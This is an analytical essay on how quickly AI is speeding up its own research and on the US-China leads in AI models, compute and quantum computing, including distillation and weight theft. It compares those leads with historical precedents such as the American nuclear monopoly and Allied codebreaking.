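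A computer had checked every step of the Yang–Mills proof. Automatic checking is a large part of why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. A system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes without waiting for a person to judge them, so it can be useful even if most of its attempts are wrong.

AI can make such work much cheaper, as software verification shows. In an October project, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, took 20 person-years. The new proofs are narrower, since some cover only inputs up to a set size, but few organisations could have paid experts to do the same for so many libraries.

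Biology is harder because a database search can suggest a discovery but seldom shows that it works. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what the system did. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, but did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If people had already found the system, the search is weaker evidence of what AI can discover, but it shows how quickly AI can go through a database.

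Medicines need years of testing in people. Insilico Medicine, a company that develops drugs with AI, is testing rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs. On September 9 it gave the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The drug had entered human trials by 2022, and patients would get it in about 2029 or 2030. Designing the molecule faster would not have removed most of that time, because researchers need it to find out whether the drug is safe and slows the disease.

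AI could shorten clinical trials by choosing better doses or more suitable patients. It could also pick drugs that fail less often, which might save more time, because most drugs that enter trials never reach the market. But doctors still have to monitor patients, and it can take a year to tell whether a drug is slowing a disease that progresses gradually.

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how quickly researchers can test ideas. A computer can score a new model automatically, but someone first has to train it, which can take thousands of chips and several months.

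### What could hold the loop back

Better AI does little to speed up research if some other part of the work becomes the bottleneck. A reader of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and need that work to make use of the code, even instant coding can at most double their output. In September, OpenAI similarly said that tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that compute could become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

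Cotra's estimate of what lies behind METR's figure shows how much those limits already matter. AI improves through larger training runs and better software. If each contributes half of the progress and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Software research needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output is the square root of labour times compute, tripling output without extra compute takes nine times the labour.

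Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the speed of progress initially took four to nine times as much labour. That figure has probably risen to about ten by now, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. On this estimate, each of Anthropic's researchers now does about ten days' work a day. This has only doubled the speed of progress, which suggests that compute is already a serious constraint.

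Limited compute could slow the loop or eventually stop it, depending on how easily labour can substitute for experiments. Under the square-root rule, a hundred times the labour on the same chips gives ten times the output, so there is no fixed ceiling. If every idea needs its own experiment of a fixed size, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully used. The truth is probably in between, since a good researcher can learn more from a small experiment than a poor one can from a large one. Eth and Davidson point to another way around the limit. Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them each year.

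Training time is a separate constraint, because a new model cannot help with research until it is trained, and training one from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think that more efficient algorithms would shorten training too, and that researchers could improve an existing model without starting again. But these quick improvements would probably run out, as Ord argues.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data, and found no significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It warned that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the analysis and that it was not confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so other researchers can't check whether METR overlooked something. Even if there is no significant bottleneck, that means only that progress can continue, and is not by itself a reason to expect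 the pace to double again.

People also decide what to research and how fast to go. OpenAI said in its September report, also called *Research acceleration*, that its researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After an incident involving its agents, OpenAI also paused some training while it improved security. The companies might hand more of these decisions to AI if it became better than people at making them, and a race would give them a reason to do so quickly. But a government or a board can order a pause, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace across the industry.

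The optimists' best reply is that these limits should already have shown up, and progress has sped up anyway. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Todd's extrapolation may be right, but it assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, which will probably matter most once coding takes little effort.

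### AI and quantum computing

AI helps people build and program quantum computers much more than quantum computers help AI. One example is error correction, in which the machine repeatedly checks its qubits for errors. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, then has to work out from the results which qubits went wrong. This is difficult because many combinations of errors produce the same results.

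In 2024 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaQubit, a neural-network decoder trained on simulated errors and on data from one of Google's chips. It made about 30 percent fewer errors than a fast standard decoder and 6 percent fewer than a very accurate but slow one. On a chip where each step up in code distance halves the errors, a 30 percent cut has about the same effect as half a step, so it would save some physical qubits. But AlphaQubit was too slow to keep up with a superconducting chip, which produces new results about every microsecond.

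AI can also make quantum programs smaller. The AI system AlphaTensor-Quantum plays a game in which the goal is to reduce the number of T gates, which take a lot of resources to protect from errors. For one kind of multiplication used in cryptography, it found a method similar to one that had taken people considerable ingenuity to devise. Claude's attack on structured lattices goes further because it is a new quantum algorithm. Better algorithms have already reduced the estimated size of a codebreaking machine, so AI could bring such a machine closer even without better qubits.

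Hardware engineers use machine learning to adjust the control signals for each qubit and to search for better chip layouts. In 2025 a Chinese team led by Pan Jianwei used AI to calculate the laser patterns that move neutral atoms into place, and arranged more than 2,000 atoms in 60 milliseconds. That time barely depends on the number of atoms, which would help in a machine with 10,000 or 26,000 of them. But AI can speed up the design of a program for half a million superconducting qubits much more than it can speed up the fabrication and testing of the qubits themselves.

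Quantum computers, in turn, have shown little sign of speeding up AI. The largest AI training runs take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A quantum computer that performed a million logical operations per second, far more than any existing machine, would take about three trillion years to perform that many. A quantum computer could help only by running an algorithm that avoids most of those operations, and nobody has found one for training language models on ordinary data.

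Quantum computers might still help AI indirectly, by supplying training data for AI models of chemistry or by helping engineers find better materials for chips. But chemistry data would do little to improve the coding and planning that drive the AI research loop, and new chip materials would take years to reach data centres.

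## How large the leads are and how fast they leak away

The best Chinese AI models perform about as well as the best American ones did seven months earlier. In superconducting quantum chips, Chinese teams have matched Google's main results one to two years after Google announced them. The advantage these lags give the leader depends on how fast each technology is advancing and how quickly the leader's knowledge reaches the follower.

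### The lead in AI models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines each model's scores on many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Many other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download and run the model. Most leading Chinese companies publish their weights and most leading American ones don't, so comparing open with closed models gives similar results to comparing Chinese with American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for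 most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The real lead is probably longer. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. American companies also hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's average. The unreleased models matter most if AI speeds up AI research, because companies would use them to do that research.

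The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, reached the top of one popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July. American and British government testers judged it about six months behind in hacking, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

The gap seems to be widening in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to nine months, as American restrictions on chip rental and on copying take effect. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, though a recent change in the index accounts for a little of that difference.

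A lead in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. METR's data suggest that progress across all developers has been about 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, a seven-month lag represents about as much progress as ten months did before.

### The gap in compute

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, chip supplies and company statements that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which draws on Epoch's analysis. Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and Epoch expects it to have 141,000 by early 2028, but Colossus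 2 is growing too.

One site is a poor measure of a country's computing capacity. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies will have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and Horinger would be less than 2 percent of that. The size of a single site matters more for training, because the largest runs need many closely connected chips.

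China has plenty of electricity but has trouble making chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that sits beside the processor. In Epoch AI's projections, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total advantage of roughly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, so its total advantage would still be about 100-fold.

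China uses far more compute than it makes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but has access to only about ten times as much. It gives four reasons: the American government has approved the sale of some powerful chips to China, smugglers bring in others, foundries such as TSMC may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers legally rent the best American chips from cloud providers. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

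The US Commerce Department has started to cut off Chinese companies' access to rented computing capacity by tightening its rules for the data centres that supply it, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

### What the compute gap should be worth

IFP has also estimated how long the American lead would be if it depended only on compute. It estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even including compute the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. This is more than the tenfold national gap because it compares only the top laboratories. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

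Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio adds about 3.25 months to the lead. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months and a 100-fold advantage about 22. IFP thinks that closing the gaps in chip controls could raise the American advantage to well over 100-fold and, together with other measures, might extend the lead to more than two years. Anthropic expects that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but its estimate is in line with IFP's.

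The observed lead is about half of what the 16-fold advantage predicts. IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. It based this estimate partly on DeepSeek's published experiments. ChinaTalk thinks that following a leader helps Chinese laboratories in other ways too. For example, training data that an American laboratory bought at a premium may sell for a tenth of the price a few months later.

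Better use of scarce chips could also account for some of the missing months. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to cut the memory a model needs while it runs. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because laboratories with more compute can test more ideas, and Chinese innovations reach American laboratories too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The estimate for distillation is plausible, but the data can't cleanly separate its effect from these other advantages.

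### Publication, people and open weights

Researchers publish much of what they learn, so followers can use their methods without having to develop them. Leading AI companies have become more secretive, and in 2023 OpenAI disclosed neither the size of GPT-4 nor the compute used to train it. But rivals can learn which approach works from even a short blog post, which is valuable when each failed experiment takes weeks of chip time.

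Researchers who return to China from American laboratories bring back details that papers leave out. Most of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees at Chinese universities, and a growing number now stay in China for their careers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. As more of them stay, China gains less experience from American laboratories but keeps talent that used to go to the United States.

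Open weights mostly spread advances out of China, because the strongest open models are Chinese. American companies can study and adapt them, and so can any third country with enough chips. A government without a leading AI company can therefore have a model four to seven months behind the best. It would still find it hard to build the next one, because it doesn't get the data and methods behind the model.

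### Distillation

Distillation saves the follower the most expensive part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A rival can instead send the finished model many problems and train its own model to reproduce the solutions, paying for the answers but not for the failed attempts. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, so a follower has more and more to save.

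In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Matching the best models takes far more data. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

That month three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

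Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models to build competitors. A columnist in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) objects to the word "theft" because distillers use the same public interface as any customer and never obtain the weights. The columnist also claims that American companies routinely distil each other's models. Distillation shortens the lag whether or not it counts as theft, though the distinction matters for law and diplomacy.

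American companies have begun to resist distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic now charges for requests that its model refuses. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90 to 99 percent cut in the data distillers collect, at a cost of perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. Even a 99 percent cut would have left 1.8 million of the 180 million messages, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But each message is less useful without the reasoning, and training a small model to match an old one takes much less data than chasing the frontier.

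Distillers will probably find ways around the new defences, as Anthropic expects. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect because customers can see the files a model edits and the tests it runs, and can check automatically whether the code works.

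Distillation is limited because it needs a stronger model to copy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Chinese media reported that Zhang thought copying could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking difficult. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

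The follower's speed therefore depends partly on what the leader releases. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays might preserve the lead or even widen it. But they would also reduce sales, and any company that delayed alone would lose customers to its American rivals.

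### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model at once. IFP thinks well-resourced states could do this today and says AI companies can't yet prevent it. It expects foreign governments to make theft a priority if an American company trains a model that can do AI research by itself.

A stolen model would erase the lead in models but not the lead in chips. Suppose both countries have the same automated researcher, but the country that built it has ten times the compute. That country can run ten times as many copies and ten times as many experiments, which gives it ten times the output under the square-root rule for labour and compute. The thief would start level and then fall behind again, though more slowly than the tenfold gap suggests, because some of the extra researchers would duplicate each other's work.

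### Can leaks keep up with faster research?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that stopping a technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. AI is most valuable when combined with factories and skilled workers, and no single country has most of those. Companies in the leading country would therefore earn more by selling abroad than by keeping their inventions at home, and foreign engineers could study what they sold. Davidson thinks sales and publications spread more knowledge than spies do.

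The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is less confident that leaks will limit a lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he supposed that AI would make progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution. He thought a power 30 years ahead in that era could have conquered the rest of the world, so at the faster pace a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. He expected leaks not to speed up as much, because people would still do the spying and copying. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until four years after the United States.

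Kokotajlo later withdrew a key part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that the original had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 36 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower discovers one a month. The leader is then three years ahead. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the follower discovers ten a month and catches up in 3.6 months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 360 ideas.

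This correction matters most when the leader contributes little of the world's progress. If nine in ten of the leader's ideas come from public research, the follower gets those too, and the lead in time shrinks quickly as research speeds up, but if each side relies entirely on its own ideas, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

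Kokotajlo still thinks leaks would be too slow to close the gap in a fast intelligence explosion. If one country is inventing at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers who need a year to take apart and copy a product will finish long after it is obsolete. Davidson answers that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replies that this works only if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, and in a fast explosion a model six months behind could be a far worse researcher.

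The growth cases show what is at stake in this dispute. Suppose the follower can copy any advance within six months. It can then never be more than six months behind, however fast the leader goes. But the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's is 2^(copying time ÷ doubling time), and that can still grow without limit. The table gives the largest multiple that the leader can reach:

| Leader's doubling time | Copying always takes 6 months | Half of the copying work speeds up with research | All of it speeds up with research |
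|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 64 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Kokotajlo's position is close to the left-hand column and Davidson's to the right-hand one. Their disagreement makes no difference if capability doubles once a year, as in the top row, but if it doubles every month, the leader is either slightly or overwhelmingly ahead depending on who is right. The middle column is perhaps the most realistic, because AI can analyse a rival's product quickly but someone still has to buy it, negotiate for chips and build the factory.

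Recent experience gives each of them some support. The AI Security Institute estimated the lag at six to ten months in 2025 and at four to seven months in mid-2026, a drop of about a third. If copying speeds up as much as research does, 1.4 times faster progress should shorten the lag by almost the same proportion. But the ranges are wide, and the gap has since grown as American companies made copying harder.

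The success of those defences is also a problem for Davidson's argument, because a few companies cut one important channel using a small share of revenue. The evidence on compute supports the argument. The United States loses much of its advantage in making chips through sales and rentals, even though Washington badly wants to keep it. To stop this, it would have to close many such routes at once, against the wishes of companies that profit from them.

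Automation would on its own close some of the routes by which a lead leaks away. Kokotajlo points out that once AI does most of the research, fewer people know the secrets and human spies have fewer places to work. Davidson agrees, but expects this to matter less than what companies choose to sell. If German firms can rent the American AI, they can use it to copy American products. Davidson also concedes that a follower might copy too slowly to keep up during a very fast intelligence explosion, but expects it to get equally good AI once progress in software runs out. Much then depends on how far ahead the leader is in factories and machines by that time. Automation also concentrates more of a laboratory's value in one file of weights, which makes a single theft more damaging.

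### The lead in quantum computing

Quantum computing has no index like Epoch's, so the best measure of the lag is the time between comparable experiments. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, has followed Google closely in superconducting qubits:

| Result with superconducting qubits | Google | USTC |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling task that was impractical for classical computers at the time | 2019 | 2021 |
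| Errors that fall as the code grows to distance 7 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Operations on logical qubits | 2024 | 2026 |

A lab can repeat a rival's experiment with worse results. In USTC's 2025 test, errors fell only about 1.4-fold with each step in code distance, compared with about twofold on Google's Willow chip. At those rates, cutting errors a thousandfold would take 21 steps at USTC and ten at Google. USTC's logical gates of December 2026, on 107 physical qubits, also had low fidelity, meaning they often failed.

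American teams are further ahead with trapped ions. No Chinese machine has matched Helios, which controls 98 ions individually with low error rates. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trapped 512 ions in 2024, but used them to simulate one kind of physical system rather than run general programs.

American groups also hold the records with neutral atoms, both for error-corrected operations and for the number trapped. USTC's fast method of arranging 2,000 atoms suggests that China is not far behind in building large arrays, though computing with them is harder. China leads in some experiments with light. Its Jiuzhang machines sample complicated patterns of photons, a task with no practical use so far. Any of these comparisons could miss secret work. The U.S.-China Commission suspects that China is doing some, and American programmes may be too.

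### Does quantum hardware leak more slowly?

A country that steals the design of a quantum chip still needs a fabrication line that can make it reliably, a refrigerator that cools it to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and engineers who know how to tune each qubit. People learn much of that skill by working beside someone who already has it. Zhang and Shen point out that the most advanced machines are so expensive and difficult to build that only a handful of institutions have done it.

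The lag is one to two years in superconducting qubits and seven months in AI models, which fits this explanation. But the quantum figure comes from only a few experiments, and distillation, which has no equivalent in quantum computing, accounts for much of the short lag in AI. Quantum researchers also publish their designs and results in far more detail than AI companies do, and the quantum lag might be longer if they didn't.

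Skilled people and equipment spread too. Pan Jianwei, who leads USTC's quantum research, earned a doctorate in Vienna and worked in Heidelberg before building up the programme in Hefei. In 2024 the United States restricted exports of advanced quantum computers and some of the refrigerators that cool them, but Chinese companies now make such refrigerators themselves. A country that can't get refrigerators can also build a type of qubit that needs lasers instead, so denying it one component doesn't stop it.

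Quantum algorithms leak as easily as other software. A published method that cuts the number of qubits needed for codebreaking brings it closer for every country. Google has withheld its attack on elliptic curves, but AI may help others rediscover it.

If its lead leaked away more slowly, the first country would have a codebreaking machine to itself for longer, but its capability wouldn't keep multiplying as it might with AI. In a two-year lead, before its rival had a codebreaking machine, it could recover about 73 keys with the 26,000-atom machine or about 58,000 with the much larger superconducting one.

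## What earlier technological leaders gained

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That lead was longer than any country has today in AI or quantum computing, but it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union or stop the Soviets from building a bomb. Half a century earlier, European armies with steamships and machine guns had conquered most of Africa. How much a leader gained seems to have depended on how far behind the weaker side was and how much the leader could build before the weaker side caught up.

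### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. Figures that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified after the Cold War show how small the American arsenal was in between:

| Year | Bombs | Combined explosive power (megatons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
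| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher estimates, 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949, but the pattern is the same. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. A trained team needed about two days to assemble one, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry it.

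Almost nobody knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, said that only a handful of officials could tell whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The Soviet government may have known more than most of Congress, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed it American production rates and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

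The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, which fits with its 1951 test of a better bomb of its own design. Spying could not have saved much more, because the country was short of uranium and still had to build reactors and a plutonium plant.

American officials badly overestimated their nuclear lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

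The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter. The United States set off the first one in November 1952, but the device was the size of a building. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953 and dropped a full two-stage hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in November 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which of these tests counts. The United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union.

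### What the United States tried to get for it

US Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union more flexible about Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made jokes about the bomb and conceded nothing. In June 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all atomic resources, eventually including the American bombs. The Soviets refused the plan, which would have required them to accept inspections and give up their own programme while the Americans still had weapons.

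Two years later Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had destroyed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost a year, and an airlift of food and coal defeated it.

The American nuclear monopoly was probably still valuable. Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the planes in the Berlin airlift, and the bomb may have discouraged Stalin from using his much larger army in Western Europe. But he may not have wanted another war anyway, so it is hard to say how much the bomb changed.

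American planners did not think atomic bombs alone would defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs, most of the arsenal at the time, on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

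### The calls for preventive war

Some influential people wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear arsenal. They included John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening war to make the Soviets accept international control of them.

People still disagree about whether nuclear weapons gave the United States a decisive advantage. A contributor to the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the country probably had one and chose not to press it. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, a sceptic answered a similar claim by arguing that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory,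 army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The Harmon report supports the sceptic, at least for the years of the American monopoly. The Americans also didn't know where all the Soviet nuclear plants were, so they could not count on destroying the programme from the air.

Calls for preventive war grew louder after the US nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed starting a war to "compel cooperation for peace". Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. By then the United States had 369 warheads and the Soviet Union five, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. If the United States could ever have used its lead, it was probably then, a year after the Soviets had supposedly caught up.

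Truman refused to launch a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a strategy review his advisers finished in April 1950, argued that many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant. It also argued that an attack probably would not make Moscow surrender or keep Soviet armies from taking most of Europe and Asia. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, rejected the idea too in 1954, asking what anyone would do afterward with a ruined territory that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

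By 1953 the American advantage in warheads over the Soviet Union had fallen from 74-fold in 1950 to 12-fold (1,436 to 120), although the absolute gap had almost quadrupled. War had looked reckless in 1950, and it looked worse each year.

Washington considered attacking to keep its lead. In AI, the country that is behind might be more tempted to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first.

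A country can also panic about a rival's lead that does not exist. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack, so they pushed for a crash programme to catch up (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The U.S.-China Commission runs a similar risk when it presumes that China is hiding its best quantum work.

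### Allied codebreaking in the Second World War

The closest precedent for a hidden codebreaking quantum computer is Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. German forces encrypted their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine with rotating wheels whose settings usually changed every day. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and others designed machines that searched for each day's settings. From 1940 the British read a growing share of German messages.

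The advantage was intermittent. In the second half of 1941 the Royal Navy used decrypted messages to steer convoys around German submarines. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for ten months. It could read them again only after British sailors took code books from a sinking submarine. The Germans had added the wheel as an ordinary security upgrade, without proof that anyone was reading their messages.

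For much of that time the Germans were also reading an Allied convoy cipher. The British found this out from decrypted German messages and replaced the cipher in June 1943.

Countries that knew the enemy's plans still needed enough ships and soldiers to act on them. In May 1941 the Allied commander on Crete had detailed warning of the German airborne invasion but lost the island. Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet was heading. The US Navy sank four Japanese aircraft carriers in the battle, but could do so only because it had three carriers of its own to send.

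Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British intelligence, thought that Ultra shortened the war by two to four years. The higher figure is hard to accept, since the United States would have had atomic bombs from August 1945 in any case. But even one year would have been an enormous gain from the work of a few thousand codebreakers and their machines.

The Allies had to give up some of the benefit to protect the secret. Before attacking a supply ship found through Ultra, they often sent a reconnaissance plane for the ship's crew to see. When American fighters shot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese naval commander, in April 1943, the Allies spread a story that observers on the islands had spotted his aircraft. The German navy investigated its losses several times and blamed radar and spies, because its experts were sure Enigma was safe. The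 British kept the secret until 1974.

The owner of a hidden quantum computer would face more suspicious targets than the Enigma codebreakers did, since governments are already replacing their encryption without proof that such a machine exists. The owner might also read less for each key broken, because a key recovered from today's web traffic often opens only one connection, while one day's Enigma settings opened the messages of a whole network. Targets that reuse the same key for years would expose more of their messages, as the German navy did.

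American codebreakers practised a version of "harvest now, decrypt later" in a project later called Venona. They collected encrypted Soviet telegrams during the Second World War and began to read some of them in 1946. This was possible because a Soviet office had printed duplicates of key pages meant to be used only once. One telegram from 1944 named scientists on the Manhattan Project, and others led investigators to Fuchs in 1949. By then a Soviet agent had told Moscow about Venona. The Soviets could change their ciphers, but they couldn't take back the telegrams that the Americans already had, and the work went on until 1980. Still, the Americans identified Fuchs only after the Soviet Union had used his information to build a bomb.

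A country can also lose a secret lead in mathematics before using it much. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974. Academics independently discovered and published them a few years later, when the government had still made little use of them.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise. Around 1860 it had about 2 percent of the world's population and, by the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates, a fifth of world manufacturing output. It had tried to keep its methods at home by barring skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843.

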